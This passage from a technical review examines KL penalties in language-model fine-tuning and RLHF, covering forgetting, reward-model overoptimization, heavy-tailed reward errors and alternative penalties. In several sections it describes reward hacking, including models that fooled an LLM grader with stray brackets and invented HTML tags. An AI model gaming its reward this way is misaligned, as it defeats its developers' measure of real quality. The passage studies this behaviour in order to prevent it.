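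The linear model also assumes that the new task has one correct output. That assumption matters more for language models, because many different responses can solve the same problem.

### When several outputs count as success

Suppose the new task in the first row accepts a change of either +1 or −3. Training a model to reproduce answers at −3 would cause forgetting of 1.8, three times as much as at +1. A model that could reach either solution, with a penalty of only β = 0.01, would move toward +1 and end with a gain of 0.99 and forgetting of 0.594. The penalty would reduce the wanted change by one percent and avoid two thirds of the forgetting. This is real protection, because the penalty changes which solution the model reaches and hardly shortens the step toward it.

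But the penalty helped only if training would otherwise have gone to −3. A method that starts at the reference and moves toward the nearest acceptable answer would have reached +1 without the penalty. *RL's Razor*, the paper by Shenfeld and colleagues that contains the frontiers mentioned earlier, examines whether reinforcement learning is such a method.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulator. For each task, they compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The SFT answers came from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and from GPT-4o for chemistry. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty, and the language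 models were trained with GRPO. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and code, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers.

With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks stayed almost level as new-task scores rose, but with SFT they fell. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss of older skills. On chemistry and tool use, SFT preserved a fair amount of old-task performance at modest levels of new-task accuracy, but beyond that, old-task performance dropped quickly. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry SFT with larger models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, the models started with better general abilities but showed the same trade-off.

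### A predictor of forgetting

To find out what separates the two methods, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller test, ParityMNIST. They trained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. The digit task accepted any digit of the right parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. One SFT version taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Another used a random mix of 0 and 4 for even digits, and of 1 and 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer with the right parity. They varied the learning rates, schedules and checkpoints to produce about 500 models with each method.

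The methods had different frontiers, but when the researchers plotted forgetting against the forward KL from the original network, measured on the digit images, models from all the methods fell on one curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variance. The researchers also compared forward KL with other measures of how far a model had moved.

| Measure of change | R² for forgetting in ParityMNIST |
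|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute change in probabilities) | 0.80 |
| Squared-distance measure of change in probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Reverse KL, which most penalties use, did nearly as well as forward KL. The two-weight example makes the poor results for weight changes less surprising, because its solution with no forgetting, (−1, 1), moves the weights about three times as far as the solution with forgetting of 0.6.

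A correlation across training runs could have many causes, so an experiment that changed the divergence directly is stronger evidence. For each image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the always-correct answer distribution closest in KL divergence to the original network's, which is in effect the filtered model of the last section. With SFT on labels drawn from that distribution, the network forgot less than with reinforcement learning and had the best trade-off in the experiment. SFT on answers from a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off. So in this setting, forgetting depended on which answers the network learned to give and hardly at all on the training algorithm.

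That result supports the protective half of the hypothesis. When several solutions are available, choosing one close to the reference model on the training prompts can preserve a skill that those prompts never use. The result comes from a network with ten outputs, where the researchers could compute the closest solution exactly.

For the language models, the same kind of fit had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating KL and accuracy, which is plausible, but the fit alone can't establish this. They also say they have no mechanism to explain why a larger shift on the new task should disrupt old knowledge. The linear model suggests a partial explanation, that old and new tasks are sensitive to the same weights, but it doesn't explain why the amount of sharing would be similar across tasks.

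### Why reinforcement learning stays close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning might keep a model close to its starting point because it trains on the model's own responses, or because it makes bad responses less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these explanations on the chemistry task with two more methods. One trained only on the model's own correct responses. The other, SimPO, learned from pairs of correct and incorrect responses that other models had written. The first method and GRPO both reached a given accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence than SimPO and SFT, so training on the model's own responses seems to explain the difference.

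They also prove a theorem for training with rewards of 0 and 1 and no penalty in the objective. Each policy-gradient update moves the model toward its current policy with the wrong answers filtered out, as far as the model can represent that policy. Under certain conditions on the set of representable policies, repeated updates converge to the policy closest to the starting one among those that always answer correctly.

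The proof requires a set of policies with a particular geometry that neural networks generally lack, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. Strictly speaking, it requires every policy to give every answer a nonzero probability, so a policy can approach perfect accuracy but never reach it. It also assumes that each update completes its projection, or that the errors from incomplete updates have a finite sum. Practical training takes many small steps instead, which matters even in a very simple case.

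Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 to two right answers, A and B, and 0.6 to a wrong answer. The always-right policy nearest to the reference keeps A three times as likely as B. Suppose training instead uses exact gradient ascent on accuracy to adjust one softmax score per answer. The gradient for each right answer is proportional to its current probability, so A's score rises faster than B's and the ratio of their probabilities grows. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, A is about 24 times as likely as B.

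The policy's reverse KL from the reference is then 1.02 nats, compared with 0.86 for the nearest policy of the same accuracy. SFT on answer B alone would end about 2.2 nats away. The example supports the theorem's broad claim, because reinforcement learning stays much closer to the reference than SFT on an unfamiliar answer does. An explicit reverse-KL penalty would still make a difference by keeping the ratio of A to B near its original value. The example does not show whether the remaining gap of 0.16 nats matters for any other skill.

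People sometimes cite *RL's Razor* as evidence for the KL penalty itself. For instance, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, say that *RL's Razor* attributes the retention partly to the KL regularization in standard policy optimization. But the main reinforcement learning runs in *RL's Razor* had no KL penalty. If on-policy training already finds a solution close to the starting model, the case for adding a penalty is weaker, because the penalty would have less effect on which solution training reaches.

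### Later tests of the prediction

Two later groups checked whether KL on the new task predicts forgetting in language models, and neither found a relation as tight as the one in ParityMNIST.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) measured forward KL for two small models, each trained on three tasks with three methods: SFT on a larger model's answers, SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, and GRPO. Across the 18 results, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit explains only about 27% of the variance in forgetting.

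Pooling the tasks is a slightly unfair test of the prediction, because KL for whole responses varies greatly with the task. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, GRPO moved Llama-3.2-1B by 70.6 nats, and its other skills improved slightly. On general-knowledge questions, SFT on the model's own answers moved Qwen-2.5-1.5B by only 3.0 nats, but its other skills fell by 14.0 points, so no single threshold in nats could separate safe from harmful training here.

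In all six combinations of model and task, GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, as *RL's Razor* predicts. Between the two kinds of SFT, however, the one with the larger divergence caused less forgetting in four of the six. With Llama on the general-knowledge questions, for example, SFT on the larger model's answers had a KL of 48.4 and lost 28.9 points, while SFT on Llama's own answers had a KL of 39.3 and lost 34.6. Divergence therefore distinguished on-policy from offline training, but did not reliably predict which offline method would cause less forgetting.

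In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) studied models learning new facts from two sets of documents: invented news stories that contradict the model's existing knowledge (KUP) and biomedical documents (BioASQ). For two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they correlated the average KL per token on the training data with forgetting on two benchmarks, IFEval (instruction following) and MATH-Hard (mathematics).

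| Model | Documents | Correlation with forgetting on IFEval | Correlation with forgetting on MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

For BioASQ, three of the four correlations are negative, meaning that models further from the reference tended to forget less. But Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that each correlation rests on only six models. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. Some models also forgot very little on BioASQ, so there was not much variation to predict. Plain fine-tuning, for example, left Llama's IFEval score unchanged at 85.25. These correlations are too weak to show that the relation between distance and forgetting reverses, but they do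 show that it is not strong and general enough for six models to reveal it.

*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) explicitly assumes a link between KL and forgetting, but only for policies with equal success on the new task. This restriction makes good sense because, at equal success, models differ in divergence only through the last two parts of the decomposition in the previous section, the rearrangement of probability among right answers and among wrong ones. The restricted claim is that unnecessary rearrangement causes unnecessary forgetting. This version is the most relevant to a penalty, but the pooled correlations above do not test it because the models in them had learned different amounts.

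### What KL on old prompts guarantees

If the prompts come from the old task instead, no empirical law is necessary. Luo and colleagues prove that small divergence there limits forgetting, and the argument takes three steps. First, if rewards on the old task vary by at most B, the change in expected reward on a prompt is at most B times the total variation between the two models' response distributions. Second, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that total variation is at most √(KL/2). Third, because the square root is a concave function, averaging over prompts preserves the inequality. The result is

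change in average old-task reward ≤ B · √( KL_old / 2 ),

where KL_old is the forward KL per response, averaged over the old task's prompts. The same argument works for reverse KL on those prompts, since total variation does not depend on the order of the two distributions.

If an old task is scored 0 or 1, an average KL of 0.02 nats per response guarantees that the average score falls by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the bound is 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Spread over a 500-token response, 0.02 nats is only 0.00004 per token, so the guarantee is useful only when the model has barely changed on the old task. A large KL_old doesn't imply a loss, since a model that starts answering old questions in a different style may have a very large KL_old and still get every answer right.

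Forward KL tracks forgetting more closely when forgetting is measured by the model's prediction loss instead of task accuracy. Störk notes that if the old model had matched the old task's data perfectly, the rise in cross-entropy loss would equal the forward KL on that data. Real language models never match their data perfectly, but the identity explains why forward KL on old prompts is a natural quantity to limit.

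No comparable bound can exist for KL on the training prompts without further assumptions about how the tasks are related. In the two-weight example, moving the weights by (2, −1) changes the new-task output by 2 − 2 = 0 and the old-task output by 2 − 1 = 1. Doubling the move doubles the forgetting, while the penalty on the new task stays at zero. Plain gradient descent from the reference would never move in that direction, because the new task provides no gradient along it. Optimizers that rescale each weight's step separately, such as Adam, can move partly in that direction.

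Luo and colleagues therefore argue that KL on the current task can stand in for KL on the old one only when the two sets of prompts are similar enough. Developers may be unable to use the old prompts directly because the data is private, lost or too large to keep.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor penalty

Even if KL on the training prompts predicted forgetting perfectly, penalizing it might not help. In the two-weight example, forgetting is always 0.6 times the gain for models that stop at different points on the path to the target, so the divergence on the new task predicts forgetting with an R² of 1. This correlation exists because learning and forgetting come from the same weight change. The penalty only changes where on the path the model stops, so it reduces both together.

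A penalty can also favor the solution that causes more forgetting. Suppose two weights each control a different new-task output, and the old task responds with strength 1 to the first weight and 0.1 to the second. The model can succeed by changing the first output by 1 or the second by 1.2. The penalty favors the first option because it is a smaller change on the training prompts, but it causes forgetting of 1, compared with 0.12 for the second. The oracle labels in ParityMNIST show that solutions closer to the original model on the new task tended to forget less in one small network, but not how often this holds in a language model with thousands of skills.

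Padmanabhan and colleagues tested directly how the penalty affects the trade-off by adding it to SFT on documents, with β = 0.1, a fairly strong setting. They also swept the learning rate for plain fine-tuning and picked the model that learned most while losing no more than about 5 points on each of instruction following, mathematics and code. This lets us compare the penalty with gentler training, which many studies don't do. The table shows two of their four models after training on the invented news, with scores in percent.

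| Model and training | Questions on new facts | IFEval | MATH-Hard | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 20.1 | 85.3 | 20.9 | 70.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 35.1 | 68.1 | 14.7 | 61.6 |
| With KL penalty | 33.7 | 64.9 | 16.1 | 61.0 |
| Plain, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 33.9 | 82.0 | 20.5 | 70.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, before | 26.4 | 72.7 | 37.2 | 71.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.6 | 64.4 | 23.9 | 56.1 |
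| With KL penalty | 37.4 | 70.0 | 36.2 | 69.5 |
| Plain, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 38.5 | 69.7 | 32.7 | 75.0 |

The penalty was close to useless for Llama. The model learned slightly more, and kept far more of all three older skills, when it was fine-tuned with a better learning rate instead. Retuning the learning rate also beat the penalty on all four measures for Qwen3-8B.

For Qwen-2.5-3B, the penalized run scored 12 points higher in mathematics and 13 higher in code than the first plain run, but 7 points lower on the new facts. It did only about as well overall as the retuned run, with a better score in mathematics and a worse one in code. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, did better than both without a reference-model penalty. It scored 45.0 on the new facts, 36.3 in mathematics and 69.5 in code, though it was 1.5 points behind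 the penalized model on IFEval.

On the biomedical documents, the penalty blocked all of the same model's learning. Its score on the new questions ended where it started, at 67.8%, while plain fine-tuning raised it to 73.1%. The penalized model also scored lower than the plain one on both IFEval and mathematics. In the linear model, a penalty cannot both reduce learning and increase forgetting, so the result must come from something the linear model leaves out or from noise.

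This comparison may understate the penalty's benefit. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained the penalized runs at the learning rate at which plain fine-tuning learned most, and they tried only one value of β. A sweep over both might have revealed a better frontier. Still, in theory, the penalty should help least in SFT on a fixed document. The document supplies one correct next token at each position, so there are few alternative solutions, and the penalty mostly just makes the model learn the document less well.

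Luo and colleagues ran the corresponding test with reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train models that handle images and text on five tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and puzzles, with and without a KL penalty on the current task's prompts. The first column of results gives the accuracy measured immediately after training on each task, averaged across tasks, and the second gives the average accuracy at the end of the sequence.

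| Model | KL penalty | Just after each task | At the end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | no | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | yes | 48.8 | 42.3 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | no | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | yes | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |

Their results are more favorable to the penalty than their conclusion, which is that it fails to mitigate forgetting and limits learning instead. With the penalty, accuracy fell four to five points less for both models. For the smaller model, this looks mainly like resistance, because the penalized version learned 7.1 points less and finished 2 points lower. For the larger model, it looks more like protection, since the penalty reduced learning by only 0.7 points and raised final accuracy by 3.7. But nearly all of that gain comes from one of the five tasks, navigation, where the penalized model finished at 32.7% and the unpenalized one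 at 15.3%.

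## In RLHF, does the penalty stop exploitation of the reward model or only slow learning?

In RLHF, the policy can raise its score by finding responses that the reward model overrates. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls, which researchers call overoptimization. The KL penalty should resist this, but it may also resist real improvement. A fair test therefore compares penalized training with unpenalized training that stops when true quality peaks.

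### The penalty as early stopping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They trained language models against the proxies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most runs had no KL penalty.

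The proxy score kept climbing, but the gold reward rose and then fell. It followed a simple curve in d, the square root of the reverse KL from the starting model:

gold reward = d · (a − b · ln d).

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data, and b was smaller for larger proxy models. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times as many nats. By this formula, a run whose quality peaks at 10 nats has lost its entire gain by 74 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

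Gao and colleagues then varied the penalty strength, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have. At a given divergence from the reference, penalized runs scored higher on the proxy, but the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty strength. The formula for the best penalized policy suggests why the proxy score improved. That policy has the highest proxy reward possible at its distance from the reference, and the proxy reward includes the proxy's mistakes.

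This is useful resistance, because a run that stops near the peak avoids the decline. In practice developers have no gold reward with which to locate the peak, so they have to guess β just as they would have to guess a stopping time. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to other training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, so even their runs without a KL penalty were constrained. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, and they did not know why.

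### What InstructGPT lost

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that human ratings of OpenAI's InstructGPT models were best when the penalty coefficient β was around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor when it was 0 or 2. Some penalty therefore helped with the task being trained. The comparison varied only the penalty, so early stopping might have helped as much.

The penalty did much less to protect older skills. The table gives scores for the largest models (175 billion parameters) with prompts that included a few worked examples.

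| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF with KL penalty | The same, plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (questions in dialogue) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (inference) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

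With the penalty in place, reinforcement learning lowered the model's scores on the first four tests by 8 to 14 points. The HellaSwag score had already dropped during SFT. The reference was the SFT model, so the penalty did not push the policy to recover what SFT had lost.

The researchers then tested whether a stronger penalty could reverse the losses on DROP and SQuAD. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference, they raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default. The reward on held-out prompts dropped significantly, yet the scores on the two tests never fully recovered. Mixing in pretraining text did reverse the losses, with little reduction in reward, and the same weight for the added text worked well for models from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters.

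In this early direct test, the stronger penalty prevented much of the new learning without fully preserving the old skills. This fits the last section's argument, since the penalty applied only to customers' prompts.

The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) is more favorable to the penalty. With β = 0.04 and its particular reward model, the Qwen team judged the KL penalty strong enough to prevent losses on tests such as common sense and reading comprehension, except for code and mathematics. The penalty needed to protect capabilities presumably depends on how strongly the reward pushes the model to change, so the two findings may both be right for their own models.

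### Averaging instead of penalizing

Researchers call the loss of older abilities during RLHF the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared a range of remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. Their main training method was rejection sampling, in which they had the model write 32 responses to each prompt, fine-tuned it on the one with the highest reward, and repeated the process. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined. Common sense improved at first, then declined too.

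Early stopping, two penalties on weight changes, a penalty on output changes, LoRA and two kinds of weight averaging all reduced both forgetting and reward. Plain averaging, which interpolates between the model's parameters before and after RLHF, almost always gave the best trade-off. In separate PPO runs with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, a larger penalty prevented some of the forgetting, but averaging was much more effective at preserving skills for a given reward.

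Averaging also compared well with mixing in pretraining text, even when there was four times as much of that text as RLHF data. Mixing did better on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that their sample of pretraining text, about 0.03% of the pretraining data, was too small to cover every skill.

Averaging also uses the reference model, but only after training. In the linear model of the last section, it would do no better than early stopping, because moving the weights partway back reduces the gain and the forgetting by the same fraction. Its advantage must come from the nonlinearity of real networks. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the older skills improved. They attribute this to low-level features that many tasks share, such as representations of words.

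The effect also appeared in Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model trained with DPO. Averaging with a separate ratio for each third of the network raised its win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its scores on the three groups of older tasks rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points. These experiments show that a KL penalty is not the best use of a reference model. But Lin and colleagues compared the KL runs only with averaging, so we can't tell from them whether the penalty beats early stopping.

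### Keeping responses varied

The penalty has a better record at preserving variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites Kirk and colleagues as finding that the KL term heavily influences the balance between diverse output and reward. *SuperHF* (2023) tests a method that fine-tunes a model on its own high-scoring responses, using LLaMA with and without a KL term. Without the term, the model reached the highest reward, but its responses were very similar to one another. With a coefficient of 0.35, the reward leveled off slightly lower, and the responses were almost as varied as the original model's.

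That is a good tradeoff, and the formula for the best penalized policy predicts it, because the penalty preserves the reference model's relative probabilities among responses with equal rewards. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical model of path-finding, but only for starting models that are already reasonably capable. If the starting model is weak, the penalty may hinder learning.

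Rewarding novelty can also keep responses varied. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* added a novelty reward to RLHF and compared the result with ordinary RLHF at β = 0.05 and β = 0.075. At both settings, the novelty reward increased diversity without lowering the quality score.

### Rare responses with enormous rewards

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the trade-off between true quality and divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that in some circumstances the penalty can't guarantee any improvement in true quality. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the reward model's error. Whether the penalty can guarantee an improvement depends on how often very large errors occur among the reference model's responses.

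A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−kt) with k > 0. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can copy the reference model almost all the time and, with probability 10/t, give a response whose error exceeds t. Those responses alone contribute at least (10/t) · t = 10 to the average reward, however large t is. The table shows the reverse KL for two error distributions.

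| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL if the tail is t⁻³ (heavy) | KL if the tail is e⁻ᵗ (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy could raise its average reward without limit while the KL penalty shrinks toward zero, by making its exploits rarer and more extreme. If the true values are light-tailed, the average true value then approaches the reference model's, because the policy hardly ever behaves differently. The penalty limits the harm in that case, but the higher reward brings no real improvement.

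This trick stops working with a light tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors and the true values are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true values have no upper limit, then the true value of the best policy grows without bound as β falls toward zero. This result can fail if the errors and true values are not independent. In one of their counterexamples, the true values are normally distributed, and the reward model makes errors only on responses within one standard deviation of the average. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but they are larger than the differences in quality. The highest rewards therefore go overwhelmingly to mediocre responses, and selecting for ever higher reward yields no improvement in the end.

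Actual reward models appear to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences from Llama-7B-chat with one of them. The scores looked roughly normal in two of the three cases and were ambiguous in the third. Kwa and colleagues also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the reference and gain only about 0.02 in reward, so the penalty would outweigh the gain.

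There are other reasons to doubt that the heavy-tailed case describes current practice. A bounded reward rules it out. Training also has to find the extreme responses, and in the first row of the table the reference model produces them once in a billion attempts. Kwa and colleagues note that their low-divergence policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may well end up elsewhere. Their more practical conclusion is that if reward models are light-tailed and quality still declines, as in Gao's curves, then errors and quality are probably not independent. In that case, the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

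### A steeper penalty

KL divergence tolerates rare exploits because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, and logarithms grow slowly. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − 1,

where the average is over the trained model's responses. In the heavy-tailed example, it is about 100,000 at the first threshold and 100 million at the second, so making the exploit rarer and more extreme now increases the penalty. More generally, if the errors have a finite standard deviation s under the reference model, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rise in average error to s · √χ². No such limit holds for KL.

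Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, arrive at the same divergence, chi-squared, by considering how much data the reward model is trained on. Human comparisons usually cover responses from the reference model, so the reward model is trained on few examples of responses the reference model rarely writes. The average ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the reference model's measures how poorly the data cover the new policy. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a chi-squared penalty, the number of comparisons needed to match a given good policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. Without a similar safeguard, a method's guarantees generally depend on the worst-covered policy the model could adopt, and they argue that a KL penalty is too weak to remove this dependence.

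*Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested chi-squared penalties in several simulated environments where agents are known to exploit the reward. The penalties applied to both the situations an agent reaches and the actions it chooses. Chi-squared was less sensitive than KL to penalty strength and often led to higher true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the underlying theory, in which the right penalty strength is σ · √(1 − r²). Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and r is its correlation with the true reward, both under the reference policy. For σ = 1, the right strength is 0.87 when the correlation is 0.5, 0.44 when it is 0.9, and 0 when it is 1.

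A steeper penalty also resists good changes more strongly. If the reference model gives a correct answer once in 10,000 attempts, raising that answer's probability to 0.9 produces a reverse KL of about 8 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 8,100. Under either measure, an equally rare exploit would receive the same penalty for the same increase, so chi-squared makes most sense where the reward model is likely to be wrong about unfamiliar responses.

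### Experiments from 2026

Newer experiments complicate the claim that only the distance from the starting model matters. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts, again with a gold reward model as the judge. They kept the reference fixed in some runs and periodically reset it to the current model in others. In theory, training for i rounds separated by these resets, with penalty strength β, has the same optimum as training once with strength β/i. But with a 1-billion-parameter model, no fixed-reference run matched the runs with resets, whatever its β. Models trained with resets won 78% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 62% for those trained with the standard penalty. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, however, the two methods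 tied at about 82%.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* makes a related argument against the standard recipe. PPO clips its updates, so the policy gains nothing by moving a token's probability more than a set factor away from its current value. Each update must therefore keep the policy close to both its current version and the reference. These drift apart during training, and the paper argues that the shrinking set of policies close to both excludes ones with high rewards. It proposes splitting the KL penalty, with a share α on the distance from the reference and the rest on the distance from the current policy.

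On a task that rewards helpfulness, standard PPO beat the starting model in 81% of comparisons, with another language model as the judge. The divided penalty raised this to 88% without clipping and 90% with it. Clipping therefore did no harm once the penalty had changed, which counts against part of the argument. If the rewards stay fixed and training converges, the paper's formula gives the same optimum as a weaker ordinary penalty of strength αβ, so the divided penalty allows no final policy that the weaker one wouldn't. The improvement probably comes from the path that training takes, as it seems to with the resets.

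Ackermann and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions against a learned reward model. They tuned the strength of each method and chose every run's stopping point by its win rate during training. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 26% before reinforcement learning, 44% after training without a penalty and 53% with a KL penalty. The two smaller models gained 4 and 6 points from the penalty. In this setting, the penalty let the models learn more of what the judge valued before exploitation set in, which early stopping alone did not achieve.

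Whether the penalty helps seems to depend largely on how easily the reward can be exploited. The same researchers trained two models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with two sources of reward. One was a program that checked the answer and its format. The other was a small language model that saw the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy in percent.

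| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Model as judge, 0.5B model | Model as judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the language model as judge, the larger model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems when trained without a penalty. Unpenalized models in these runs learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented the collapse and still allowed an 18-point improvement. Early stopping might have closed part of the gap, because the smaller model's accuracy peaked early and then fell in an unpenalized run. With the program as judge, there was much less to exploit, and the penalty lowered the smaller model's result by 8 points and barely changed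 the larger one's.

Even the penalized model fell 17 points short of what it reached with the program's reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularization a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without making the reward more accurate.

The last row of the table shows that protection against exploitation does not require a reference model. The gradient penalty discourages solutions where a small change in the model's parameters would sharply change its reward, on the theory that exploits tend to be solutions of this kind. It beat the KL penalty in all four columns, though Ackermann and colleagues caution that it could fail if a reward model overrates a broad class of bad responses.

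## What happens when the penalty is removed from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks?

For many tasks, a program can decide whether a response is right. It can compare a final number with the known answer, run code against tests or check the solution to a puzzle. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the results of these checks as the reward, and it is a standard way to make models better at mathematics and programming.

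Most of these experiments use GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response with the group. A response's advantage is its reward, usually 1 or 0, minus the group's average reward. The original version also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In that version, if one response out of eight is right, its advantage is about 2.65, and each wrong response gets about −0.38. Training raises the probability of the tokens in responses with positive advantages and lowers it for those with negative advantages. The original algorithm also has a KL penalty, which many developers now leave out.

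Since a checking program is hard to exploit, the main remaining reasons for a penalty are to preserve older skills and keep training stable. However, the penalty might slow learning.

### Current practice

DAPO, an open-source training recipe from 2025, dropped the penalty. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists it among several recipes with rule-based rewards that omitted the penalty to improve performance. ProRL, a recipe for unusually long training runs, kept the penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with the current version of the model being trained.

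Some projects omit the KL penalty, while others vary it during training. The standard GRPO baseline in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) has no penalty, like the recent recipes that Lambert mentions. In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) mention one project that trains without the penalty and adds it in a second stage, and another that increases it gradually.

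Where developers keep the penalty, it can be very weak. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used β = 0.001 for 500 training steps. At that strength, a response that training has made 148 times more likely loses only 0.005 from a reward of 1. With this penalty, GRPO raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.5% to 53.4%, so the penalty can't have impeded learning much. Removing such a weak penalty would be little evidence of what a stronger one does.

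### Retention with and without the penalty

Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0) on Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, then measured forgetting on the other two tasks and on tests of mathematics and safety. The two settings produced similar combinations of gain and forgetting, except in the Llama models trained on instruction following.

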